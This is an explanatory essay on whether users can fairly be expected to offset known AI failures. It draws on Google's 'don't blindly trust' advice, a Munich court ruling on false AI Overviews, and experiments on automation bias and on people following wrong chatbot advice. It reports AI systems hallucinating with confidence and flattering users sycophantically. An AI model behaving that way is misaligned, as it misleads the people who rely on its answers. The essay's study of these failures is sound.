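# Can users be expected to compensate for the known failures of AI systems?

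## What users are being asked to do

Developers know about many kinds of AI mistakes before they release a product. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini runs on a language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next, and likely text is sometimes false. A developer can respond to a known fault by changing the product, but it can also leave some of the fault in place and ask users to make up for it by checking answers, consulting other sources and remembering what kind of system they are using. These requests now appear in notices under answers, in advice from executives and in arguments before courts. Whether it is reasonable to rely on users to do this depends partly on how attentive people are and partly on what is fair to ask of them.

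### The exchange of November 2025

In an interview published on 18 November 2025, the BBC asked Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, whether Gemini was always accurate. Pichai replied that Gemini uses Google Search to make its answers more accurate, but that the underlying models predict what comes next and "are prone to errors". He said people therefore have to learn to use the tools "for what they're good at and not blindly trust everything they say" (Search Engine Journal, *Google CEO Sundar Pichai Says Information Ecosystem Is Richer Than AI*). *Don’t ‘blindly trust’ AI, says Google boss* (Claridge, 2025) also reports his advice to draw on a range of sources.

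The interviewer pressed Pichai on whether Google bore a special responsibility if information was becoming less reliable, since its researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and its rivals. Pichai granted that this would be true if people relied on AI systems alone. He said they do not have to, because students have teachers, patients have doctors, and journalism still matters.

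Gina Neff, professor of responsible AI at Queen Mary University of London, urged Google to take more responsibility for accuracy instead of shifting the problem to users. In remarks carried in BOOM's *Sundar Pichai Warns*, she said that AI systems often "make up answers to please us" and that this becomes dangerous when the subject is health or news.

Search Engine Journal objected that headlines quoting the phrase about blind trust misrepresent Pichai, whose point was that AI is one source among many. That seems right about his emphasis, but in his account users must still do the checking, because teachers, doctors and newspapers correct a wrong answer only when somebody consults them.

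In July 2023, when Google's chatbot was still called Bard, the head of Google in the UK, Debbie Weinstein, told the BBC that it was not really the place to look for specific information. She recommended checking its output with a search engine, though Fortune (2023) pointed out that Bard's homepage left out this advice. Weinstein could assume that the search engine and the chatbot were separate, but Google has since added AI Overviews, summaries written by Gemini, to its search results. A person who goes to Google to check one AI answer may well find another. The notice attached to these summaries has also changed to ask users to check the responses. Shibu (2025), in *Google CEO Warns Against ‘Blindly Trusting’ Whatever AI Says*, quoted it as "AI responses may include mistakes", but by July 2026 it read "AI can make mistakes, so double-check responses", according to Boyd (2026) in *Is AI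 Responsible for Misleading Us?*.

In 2026 Google used the same advice as a legal defence. AI Overviews had falsely linked two Munich publishers to scams, and on 28 May a regional court in the city issued an interim injunction, which *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes. Google had argued that users could follow the links and verify the sources, and that they knew not to trust AI output blindly. DW reports that the judges rejected this defence, treated the overview as a self-contained statement, and found that it gave readers no indication that the content was unreliable. Boyd says Google plans to appeal, and The Decoder (2026) reports that the company repeated in its response to the ruling that "people can dig deeper and verify".

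### The guidance and the faults behind it

The usual guidance comes down to a handful of instructions, and they answer to different faults.

The advice to "check important facts" is a response to hallucination, in which a language model presents a false statement as fact. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that fabricated content is hard to detect because it comes in the same fluent and often confident language as everything else. Users can usually tell how much would go wrong if an answer were false, but they have little evidence of how likely it is to be false, so they have to judge which facts are "important" enough to check by the stakes alone.

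The instruction not to use the system as the only source also helps with hallucination, but it is the main defence against sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when they are wrong. Suppose a woman describes a quarrel with her sister and asks whether she was right to stop calling. A sycophantic reply will take her side, and it may contain no false fact that she could look up. She needs an opinion from someone who is not already inclined to agree with her, so a second chatbot with the same tendency would not help, nor would a friend she picked for sympathy. Neff's phrase about made-up answers that please covers both hallucination and sycophancy, which often occur together, but a user who has guarded against one may still be exposed to the other.

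Users are also reminded that a chatbot is not a person. The reminder is meant to counter anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits such as feelings, intentions or understanding to something that is not human. Chatbots encourage this by asking follow-up questions and using empathetic language, and Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which this style influences how competent and trustworthy users think a system is. Unlike the advice about facts and sources, the reminder calls for a frame of mind rather than a specific action, and neither the user nor the company can easily tell whether the user has maintained it.

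Pichai also said that people should learn what the tools are good at, which addresses the tools' uneven ability. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the performance of leading systems "jagged" because they answer expert-level science questions but struggle with tasks such as counting the objects in a picture. A person's success at something hard is decent evidence that they can do something easier, but a user who judges a chatbot this way will misjudge it.

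All of these are predictable failures, meaning that the developer knows their kind and rough frequency in advance but not which answers will contain them. In an April 2026 letter to a committee of the British parliament, Google (2026) reported that Gemini 3 Pro scores 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual correctness. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How Google’s “Near-Accurate” AI Overviews Fuels Misinformation* reports that AI Overviews improved from 85% to 91% on the related SimpleQA test. The two scores measure different things, and neither gives the error rate for everyday questions, which differ from test questions. But a company with such figures knows that some of its users will get false answers this week, without knowing which users. Google's letter describes technical work on accuracy alongside an aim to "empower users", partly through media literacy tools and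 training in schools and libraries, so Google presents the two approaches as complements.

The difference between knowing how often a system fails and knowing when it has failed affects what help a company can offer. A disclaimer accompanies every answer and says that the system is an AI or can make mistakes. A case-specific cue indicates how likely a particular answer is to be wrong, for instance by highlighting a date that the model produced with low confidence. Disclaimers are easy to write, but cues are hard to produce because, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, current language models cannot reliably express how uncertain they are. Some critics of the companies nevertheless want more disclaimers. In comments on the MIT Media Lab's site about health answers in Google's search results, Pat Pataranutaporn of MIT said that disclaimers interrupt automatic trust, a claim that experiments can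 test.

Two other kinds of help target the user's habits. AI literacy is knowledge of how AI systems work and fail, and the skill to use them accordingly. Cognitive forcing is an interface design that makes the user think before accepting an answer, for example by asking for their own answer first.

### Relying too much, too little, or on the wrong things

Overreliance means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. For example, a traveller asks a chatbot whether she needs a visa, gets a mistaken "no", and stops looking. Underreliance means rejecting an output that is right. A cook asks whether his sauce will freeze, gets a correct "yes", and throws the sauce away because he has heard that chatbots make things up. Appropriate reliance means accepting output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

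| | The output is right | The output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The user accepts it | Appropriate reliance | Overreliance |
| The user rejects it | Underreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Automation researchers use a different pair of terms, which separates mistakes by what the system did. An error of commission is acting on wrong automated advice, as when a driver follows the navigation system the wrong way down a one-way street. An error of omission is missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it, as when a student hands in an essay with "form" instead of "from" because the spell-checker did not underline it. Both stem from automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or the lack of a warning, instead of looking for evidence oneself. The usual guidance, such as "Double-check responses", deals mainly with errors of commission. Users can follow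 it by checking the statements on the screen, but it does not tell them what the answer left out, such as a drug interaction or a contract clause.

Reliance also differs from trust. Ibrahim and colleagues treat trust as a psychological state, a willingness to be vulnerable because one has positive expectations of another, and overreliance as a behavior. For example, someone with a deadline in ten minutes may paste in an answer she does not much trust because she has nothing else written.

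"Trust it less" is a poor summary of appropriate reliance. Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. A user who accepts every answer ends up with 90 correct answers and 10 cases of overreliance. Now suppose she becomes warier and rejects 30 answers without knowing which are wrong. On average, she rejects 27 right answers and 3 wrong ones. Overreliance falls from 10 cases to 7, but underreliance rises from none to 27. If she can answer 60% of such questions correctly by herself, she gets 18 of the 30 right and finishes with 81 correct answers, compared with 90 when she accepted everything.

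Let p be the system's accuracy, q the accuracy of whatever the user falls back on, and r the share of answers she rejects at random. Her final accuracy is (1 − r)p + rq, which equals p + r(q − p). Indiscriminate wariness therefore improves her results only if q is greater than p, meaning her fallback is more accurate than the system. That may be true if she has a good reference work, but it often won't be if she has only her memory.

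Users do better when they can tell wrong answers from right ones. If the same user rejects 8 of the 10 wrong answers and only 2 of the right ones, and then gets 6 of those 10 questions right by herself, she finishes with 94 correct answers. She does much better than the indiscriminate doubter while rejecting a third as many answers. A warning can easily make people reject more answers, which would look like success in a study that measures only how often they accept wrong ones. A good evaluation also has to measure how often they reject right ones.

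The table assumes that someone can tell which outputs are wrong, which is true for questions about visas or freezing sauce. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that people also ask chatbots about life choices and ethics, where no agreed benchmark exists and an answer may be partly right, so overreliance there is harder to detect and may matter more.

### Three tests in the word "reasonable"

When a company says it is reasonable to expect users to check AI answers and a critic disagrees, they may be addressing different questions. One is whether people can do it. To double-check an answer, a person has to suspect that it might be wrong, know where else to look, spend the time, judge between conflicting accounts, and act on the result. The check fails if any of these steps fails, and experiments have found that people often defer to automated advice even when it is mistaken. Surveys of behaviour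 are weaker evidence of this ability than they may appear. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East mentions a report in which only 8% of people consistently cross-checked AI answers, but a person who does not check may be able to and have decided that the answer was not worth the trouble.

Another question is whether following the guidance prevents the harm. The Munich case shows how it might not. AI Overviews linked publishers to scams, but the people reading the notice were strangers searching for the publishers' names. The publishers' reputation depended on whether those strangers checked what they read, and a publisher loses customers among those who don't, however many others do. Even a reader who checks can be misled if the page she consults repeats the same mistake.

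Fairness is a separate question, and Boyd addresses it with an example. A friend recommends a new restaurant, confidently gives directions, and adds that nobody is perfect. The directions are wrong. When the lost diner complains, the friend replies that he gave a warning and the diner should have double-checked. Boyd thinks the friend still owes an apology, because a general reminder that one can err does not cancel responsibility for a particular false statement. Someone seriously worried about being wrong would withdraw the statement or not make it. The example is persuasive, but partly because Boyd stipulates that the restaurant is too new to appear on Google Maps, so the diner had no easy way to check. If every map showed it, many people would blame the diner more, which suggests that judgements of fairness depend partly on how feasible the check was.

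A demand can pass one of these tests and fail another. A hospital may fairly expect a radiologist to look for tumours that the software did not mark, since that is her job, but doing so may take more vigilance than anyone can sustain over hundreds of clean scans. A pensioner might be able to check every line of a chatbot's summary of his gas bill, and catch an error by doing so, and still have good reason to resent having to do it.

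The answers may also vary with the user. Bengio and colleagues put the number of people who use leading AI systems every week at 700 million or more. The demand looks fairest for professionals, who have training, access to good sources and often a duty to verify, although Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who filed a brief with six non-existent citations from a language model. Professionals also lack expertise outside their field. A lawyer who asks a chatbot about a pain in her chest may be doing so because she cannot judge the answer. Children have less background knowledge with which to question a confident reply and less practice in telling good sources from bad. Pichai suggested that the student talk to a teacher, but this leaves the checking to another adult, who may not know that the student asked a chatbot.

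## Why people accept wrong answers from automated systems

In the 1990s, psychologists began measuring how often people catch an automated system's mistakes. Computers had by then taken over much of the work of navigating aircraft and monitoring their instruments. The aviation industry had introduced these systems to reduce human error, but researchers found that they also led to errors that people working without them rarely made.

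### The cockpit experiments

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended what to do. Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, *Automation*, describes the experiment in detail.

Eighty undergraduates each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. Their most demanding task was to use a joystick to keep a symbol for their aircraft aligned with a moving circle. They also had to press a button whenever a map showed the aircraft passing a waypoint, and other buttons when any of four gauges entered a red zone. The eight flights contained 100 waypoint and gauge events in total.

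Half the students had an automated aid, which was meant to announce each event on screen and recommend a response. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and each failure was an opportunity for an error of omission. On six other occasions it recommended something that the gauges or the map contradicted, and each of these was an opportunity for an error of commission. The researchers told these students that the aid could miss events and give faulty instructions but that their other instruments were always accurate, so the students should have followed the instruments whenever the two disagreed.

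Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six critical events, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. (The report's discussion gives the aided students' accuracy on these events as 65%, but the average implies 59%.) When the aid recommended the wrong action, students took it 3.92 times out of six on average, and 23% of them took it all six times.

These students underestimated the aid. On average they thought it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, and all of them recalled afterwards that the gauges were accurate. They already knew what a disclaimer would have told them, that the aid could miss events, and they had perfectly reliable gauges on the same screen. Students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and waypoints tended to make more errors of both kinds. The correlation was 0.44 for omissions and 0.66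 for commissions, but the sample was only 39 people, who answered after the flights, so it is hard to know whether the attitude caused the errors.

Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for the others. They responded correctly to about 11 more of the 88 events where the aid was right and about 6 fewer of the 12 where it failed. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) argued that the disparity in responses "should set off alarm bells" about cockpit design. The aid was worth having if every correct response counts equally, but an airline would judge it differently if one of the 12 failures came during an engine fire.

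Skitka then tested remedies on 144 more students, 48 flying alone and 96 in pairs. Some were told that they could verify the aid's instructions, some that they must, and some also received an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half the crews saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction. Neither a second crew member nor the word "Verify" significantly reduced either kind of error, although an experiment of this size could have missed a small benefit. Students told that they must verify every instruction still followed an average of 3.31 of the six wrong ones, not reliably fewer than the 3.84 among those told only that they could. The explanation reduced these commission errors to 2.59 but had no significant effect on omissions.

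Professional pilots made both kinds of error, as students did. In *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, which display flight information on computer screens, fly scenarios that contained opportunities for each kind. The researchers tried to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this pattern only in an analysis after the fact, so conscientious pilots may simply both feel more accountable and check more.

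The pilots were also likely to "remember" cues they had expected but that were not there. For example, a pilot who shut down an engine after a false fire warning might sincerely report having seen the engine's temperature rise. People's reports that they checked something are therefore weak evidence that they did.

### How attention moves away from the check

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and traced both kinds of error to how people distribute their attention.

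People start to accept a system's wrong answers because it is usually right. In Skitka's first experiment, 88 of the automated aid's 94 messages were correct, so a student who checked every message against the instruments would have found only six errors. When most checks find nothing, checking comes to seem unnecessary.

Other tasks then compete for the person's attention. Parasuraman and Manzey found that people monitor automation poorly mainly when they have manual work to do at the same time. In the flight task, a student who neglected the joystick saw the circle drift away at once, but neglecting a gauge usually had no consequence because the aid announced the event anyway. People shift their attention to work that visibly suffers without it, so the student may check the gauges less often without deciding to.

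When the system makes a mistake, she may miss it because she is looking elsewhere. She may also look straight at the gauge and misread it because she expects it to agree with the message. Parasuraman and Manzey discuss experiments in which people looked at the information that contradicted the automated advice and followed the advice anyway. The pilots' false memories fit this explanation, since they reported what they expected to see. Most lapses cause no harm because the system is usually right, so the habit grows stronger until the person notices a failure and starts checking again.

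One of Skitka's results fits this account less well. If the aid freed attention for the joystick, students who had it should have kept the aircraft better aligned, but there was no significant difference. They also found the task just as difficult and reported just as much effort. The measure of tracking may have been too noisy to show a benefit. Some students may also have checked the gauges less because they felt that was now the aid's job, as the correlations with off-loading responsibility suggest.

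The attention account helps explain why experts are affected too. Expertise helps a pilot interpret a gauge once she looks at it, but she still can't look at two things at once. A pilot who has seen the same system work on hundreds of flights also has better grounds for relying on it than a student with ten minutes of practice. Parasuraman and Manzey found these problems in both novices and experts and concluded that simple practice does not remove them. Mosier's later work found experienced pilots more susceptible to errors of omission. In other trials, trained physicians also deferred to wrong advice.

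Chatbot users often ask one question and read one answer without doing another task at the same time, so their attention may be much less divided. If divided attention were the only reason people accept wrong answers, chatbot users should be better at catching mistakes than people who are multitasking.

### Wrong answers from chatbots

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested this with puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

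In their first experiment, 359 people in a university laboratory answered seven such questions, 121 of them alone and 238 with access to an AI assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. For each question, hidden instructions made the assistant give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. Because the researchers planted the errors, it matters little that newer models would solve these puzzles easily.

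Participants consulted the assistant on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. They could therefore tell the two apart to some extent, but they still followed most of the wrong advice.

The 79.8% figure overstates how often the assistant misled people. Its wrong answers were the intuitive ones, and participants working alone got only 45.8% of the questions right, so many who followed bad advice would have made the same mistake without it. Overall accuracy is a better measure of the harm. It rose to 71.0% on questions where the assistant was set to be right and fell to 31.5% where it was set to be wrong. Both figures include questions on which participants never opened the chat. If the assistant's availability made no difference on those questions, the drop of about 14 points came entirely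 from the 53% on which they consulted it, and consulting a wrong assistant lowered accuracy by about 27 points.

People with access to the assistant were also more confident in their answers than people without it (77.0% compared with 65.3%). Their confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers it gave them increased.

Lack of time doesn't seem to be the main reason people accept wrong answers. In a second experiment with 485 people, when participants consulted the assistant, those with 30 seconds per question followed its wrong advice 72.3% of the time, and those with unlimited time did so 74.6% of the time.

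Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. Wharton Executive Education (2026), presenting the work to managers, reports their view that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. The experiments support a narrower claim. Shaw and Nave counted every wrong answer a participant took from the assistant as surrender, but some participants may have read its explanation carefully and found it convincing. Telling those people to think harder would probably not help much.

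Even when people reject a wrong answer, they don't always find the right one. Across all the experiments, when participants consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they followed it 73.2% of the time, rejected it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still answered incorrectly 7.1% of the time. Participants therefore got the question wrong in about a quarter of the cases where they rejected the assistant's wrong answer.

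The main measure in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) was whether people declined to answer, which Shaw and Nave did not test. Declining is often the best response for someone who doesn't know and can't check. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Some could consult an AI model, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, which the researchers had found was almost always wrong on these questions. Everyone could say "I don't know" or leave the answer blank.

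In the first experiment, people without the model declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people with access to it. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 310 new participants, using answers the model had produced earlier. This time the figures were 44% and 3%.

In the later experiments, the researchers also scored answers for correctness. When participants were not paid for accuracy, those without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and those with it got 9.2%. People with AI gave more answers but fewer correct ones, so the wrong advice must have replaced some correct answers as well as filling in blanks. Their average confidence was 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 for people without AI.

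In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, much as Google's AI Overviews appear above search results. When participants were not paid for accuracy, "I don't know" answers fell from 35% to 1% and correct answers fell from 27% to 7%. Such advice can therefore mislead people who never chose to ask a chatbot.

### What money and feedback changed

Marcoccia and colleagues also tested whether people would be more careful if mistakes cost them money. In three of the experiments, some participants gained ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and gained or lost nothing if they declined to answer. Under these rules, it pays to answer only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. The table shows average results for the six questions.

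| Experiment | Money at stake | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, rule stated once | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Advice on request, reminder at every question | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Advice shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
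| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Putting money at stake helped somewhat. Participants with AI got more answers right in all three experiments, and those who could choose whether to ask for advice asked less often (in the experiment with reminders, on 4.53 of six questions instead of 5.27). But participants with AI were still far less willing to say "I don't know" than people without it.

In the experiment with reminders, people with AI and money at stake got 16% of the questions right, declined to answer 8% and got the other 76% wrong. They lost an average of about six cents per question, compared with about half a cent for people without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI advice changes people's willingness to use their own judgement, not their capacity to do so, because people did better when they had a reason to. The improvement suggests that some of the deference was a choice,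 but nobody could win or lose more than 60 cents, so these experiments cannot show how people would behave if a mistake cost them their savings.

Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, combined money with feedback. One group received 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and found out after each question whether they had been right. When they consulted the assistant, they rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed more of its correct answers, 92.2% compared with 87.6%, so they had become more selective and not just warier.

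The same people received both the money and the feedback, so the experiment can't show which made the difference. The distinction matters for chatbots because companies could remind users what is at stake, but they usually can't tell them right after an answer whether it was correct. A traveller who gets a wrong answer about a visa may not find out until she reaches the airport.

Wrong advice still did harm when people were given both money and feedback. They got 64.2% right on questions they had to answer without the assistant, but only 45.5% when the assistant was set to be wrong, a drop of about 19 points. In the control group, the figures were 42.4% and 30.7%, a drop of about 12 points. The drop was larger with money and feedback because they improved people's own reasoning, so people had more correct answers to lose.

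### When following the system is sensible

Participants in the study by Marcoccia and colleagues could reasonably expect the AI model to do better than a guess. Researchers had given it to them to help with questions that most of them could not answer, and they had no indication that it was bad at these questions. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the participants cannot have been sensibly relying on a good tool, because its advice was nearly always wrong, but the participants didn't know that. They also faced no consequences for a wrong answer when no money was at stake.

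Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers would fall as far if the AI were usually right. They chose questions that make a model invent answers. When they tried GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. The fall in "I don't know" answers from 27.5% to 9.2% therefore shows what can happen when a chatbot is wrong, but doesn't measure how often that happens. The researchers also did not record whether participants consulted other sources.

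Skitka's students had less reason to accept the aid's errors, since they knew that the gauges were always right. Yet they too did better overall with the aid, and Shaw and Nave's first experiment shows that even an assistant that is wrong about half the time can help on average. If half the questions had good advice and half had bad, people with access to the assistant would have averaged about 51% correct, compared with 45.8% for people working alone, and a more accurate assistant would have helped more. Bad advice can spoil an answer only if the person would otherwise have been right, and people working alone got more than half of these puzzles wrong.

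It can make sense to accept most of what a reliable system produces, and whether a particular answer is worth checking depends on how much effort the check takes and what is at stake. But people seem to have a poor sense of which answers to doubt. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people's confidence was about the same whether the assistant was set to be right or wrong. Confidence was somewhat informative, since each additional ten points went with 22% higher odds of being right, but it did little to separate good advice from bad.

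*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports on a task in which people wrote plans and could ask an AI system for advice. People who were more confident in themselves wrote more complete plans if they declined the advice, but less complete plans if they took it. If this holds elsewhere, people who decide what to check by how sure they feel will often check the wrong things. However, participants chose whether to ask for advice, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Those who asked also produced more complete plans overall, perhaps because they copied detailed advice with little editing.

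Film trivia and logic puzzles are unlike most of what people ask chatbots. A patient asking about his own medicine has more reason to check the answer than someone earning a few cents in an experiment, but he may also find it harder to recognise a wrong one.

### Ignoring good advice

People also reject correct answers. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected 7.3% of the assistant's correct answers in the first experiment and about 20% in the second when they had unlimited time. In the second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants used the assistant once or never, and those among them with unlimited time got 51.5% of the questions right. People who used it more often got 80.0% right when it was set to be correct and 20.4% right when it was set to be wrong.

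The assistant was wrong half the time, so people who avoided it did no worse than the frequent users, whose two scores average about 50%. If the assistant had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved in the same way, the frequent users would have scored about 74%, and those who avoided it would still have scored about 51.5%. The frequent users also trusted AI more and enjoyed effortful thinking less, so the comparison is only a rough guide to how much accuracy people lose by avoiding a good assistant.

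Earlier research often found this underreliance. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people typically move only about a third of the way from their own estimate towards an adviser's, even when moving halfway would be more accurate. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people often stop using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it is more accurate than the human alternative.

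Differences between the studies help reconcile these findings with the chatbot experiments. In the research on advice, people usually have their own estimate before they hear anyone else's, while someone who goes straight to a chatbot may never form one. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also saw the algorithm fail, whereas Marcoccia and colleagues' participants saw only fluent answers, with no indication of which were wrong. Everyday chatbot users notice some mistakes and miss others, so the same person may be too trusting in one area and too suspicious in another. A cook who catches a chatbot getting an oven temperature wrong may then ignore its correct advice about food safety, yet still accept its answers about tax because she wouldn't notice a mistake there.

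## What checking costs the user

Skipping a check can be sensible when checking takes effort and the system is usually right. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is often such a strategic choice rather than an unavoidable bias. In five experiments, 731 people looked for the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI system that was sometimes wrong. Explanations made no difference to how often people accepted wrong answers in easy mazes, but people accepted fewer with explanations in hard mazes, where checking an explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. Overreliance also fell when the explanations were easier to follow and when people were paid more for accuracy.

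A fixed bias would not change with effort and pay in this way. But the effort of checking can't be the whole explanation, because Skitka's students needed only a glance at their gauges to check the aid, and they still followed many of its wrong instructions.

### When a check pays

Let p be the chance that an answer is wrong, d the chance that a check would reveal the error, L the loss from an error that nobody catches, and c the cost of checking. A check prevents an average loss of p × d × L, so it pays when

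p × d × L > c

Strictly, L is the loss that a successful check avoids, so it excludes the time needed to correct the error.

Illingworth (2026), in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, estimates that it takes about two minutes to open a source and check a figure, and perhaps ten to read around it. Suppose a check takes four minutes and catches 80% of errors. If 5% of answers are wrong, the check is worthwhile only when an uncaught error would lose the user more than 100 minutes, because 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4. If 1% are wrong, the loss has to exceed 500 minutes, which is more than eight hours. Checking is still worthwhile for a traveller who could lose a holiday over a visa, but probably not for a cook who wants to know whether his sauce will freeze.

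How long a check takes depends on the kind of error. Illingworth reports that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, summarised his own paper as proving that poetry improves memory by 27%. The paper was a qualitative study unrelated to memory. He says that invented references have since almost disappeared from the answers he gets, and that the usual fault is now a summary that overstates its source, for instance by presenting a correlation as a cause. A two-minute check would confirm that the source exists but could easily miss the overstatement. If catching it takes ten minutes of reading, the threshold at an error rate of 1% rises from 500 minutes to 1,250.

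Longer outputs also take longer to check. A report with 40 factual claims, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, has about a one-in-three chance of containing an error, and checking every claim at four minutes each takes 160 minutes. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) cites figures from GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI systems on professional tasks. Experts took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a finished version, so if someone reviewed the whole draft, the work would be at most 3.7 times faster, even if the draft were instant. *Alignment Debt* (2025) points out that checking takes even more effort and money where reference sources are scarce and mobile data is costly.

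Lijo also reworks an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a business task that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants who had the model and an overview of how to prompt it finished 11.5 minutes sooner than those without the model, but were wrong 24.5 percentage points more often. The time saved was worth it only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to deal with later. With a real client, it would surely take longer. In an experiment, a wrong answer may have had very little consequence for the consultants, so they may have been right to hurry. They may instead have trusted the model too much, and Lijo notes that the published data fit either reading.

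### Errors that sensible users leave in place

Users can be right to skip checking an AI system's answers even when the errors are worth preventing. Suppose a million people each get one answer, 1% of the answers are wrong, and each uncaught error wastes 100 minutes. If a check takes four minutes and catches 80% of errors, it saves each person only 0.8 minutes on average, so none of them should check. The 10,000 errors then waste a million minutes in total. If everyone checked, they would save 800,000 of those minutes but spend four million on checking. A developer who halved the error rate would save them 500,000 minutes without asking them to check anything.

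A check can be worth making overall but not for the user when the loss falls on other people, as it did on the Munich publishers. Suppose a wrong answer wastes 100 minutes of the user's time and 1,900 minutes of other people's. At an error rate of 1%, a four-minute check prevents an average loss of 16 minutes, so it is well worth making. But only 0.8 of those minutes are the user's own, so she will skip the check if she considers only her own time. Users who think this way will check too little whenever their mistakes affect other people, for example when an employee forwards an AI summary to twenty colleagues.

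### Knowing the rate without knowing the error

If a user knows only that 1% of answers are wrong, and her questions all matter equally, she should check either all of the answers or none.

A cue that showed which answers were more likely to be wrong would change this. Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the product marks 100 answers as doubtful, including 7 of the wrong ones. A marked answer is then wrong 7% of the time, so the four-minute check is worth doing if an error would lose the user more than about 71 minutes, instead of 500. Only 3 of the 900 unmarked answers are wrong, so the threshold for checking those rises to 1,500 minutes.

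| Answers the user checks, out of 1,000 | Time spent | Errors caught on average |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 4,000 minutes | 8 |
| 100 chosen at random | 400 minutes | 0.8 |
| The 100 marked answers | 400 minutes | 5.6 |

These numbers are hypothetical, and a real cue might be less accurate. Without a cue, users have to guess where a system is likely to fail, and they often base that guess on what they have seen it get right.

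In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024), participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles. They trained a program on these judgements to predict people's expectations, and compared its predictions with the answers of eight models.

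GPT-4 matched people's expectations best, scoring 0.569 out of 1, for a user who relies on a model whenever she thinks it is more than 50% likely to be right. It still came first at a threshold of 90%, but it came last at 99%, with a score of 0.379. The best model at 99% scored only 0.392, so the result is better evidence that GPT-4 lost its advantage for very cautious users than that it was much worse for them.

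Individual cases show how people's guesses about what a model can do go wrong. Llama-2 70B, a model from Meta, correctly worked out how much of each extra dollar a household would spend. People who saw this became more confident that it could do a basic arithmetic problem, but it got that problem wrong. It also kept track of which position each player held in one football puzzle but failed on an almost identical one.

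Vafa and colleagues show that such inferences can make a better model do worse in use. In their example, one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic questions, and it gets them all right. If she concludes that the second model can do all mathematics and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of its answers will be wrong.

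The eight models date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones would answer many of these questions correctly. People may also have become better at predicting them. But the abilities of leading systems remain uneven, so these predictions can still be wrong.

### When there is no false statement to find

Checking facts does little against sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that a chatbot can mislead even an ideal reasoner by choosing which true examples to give her.

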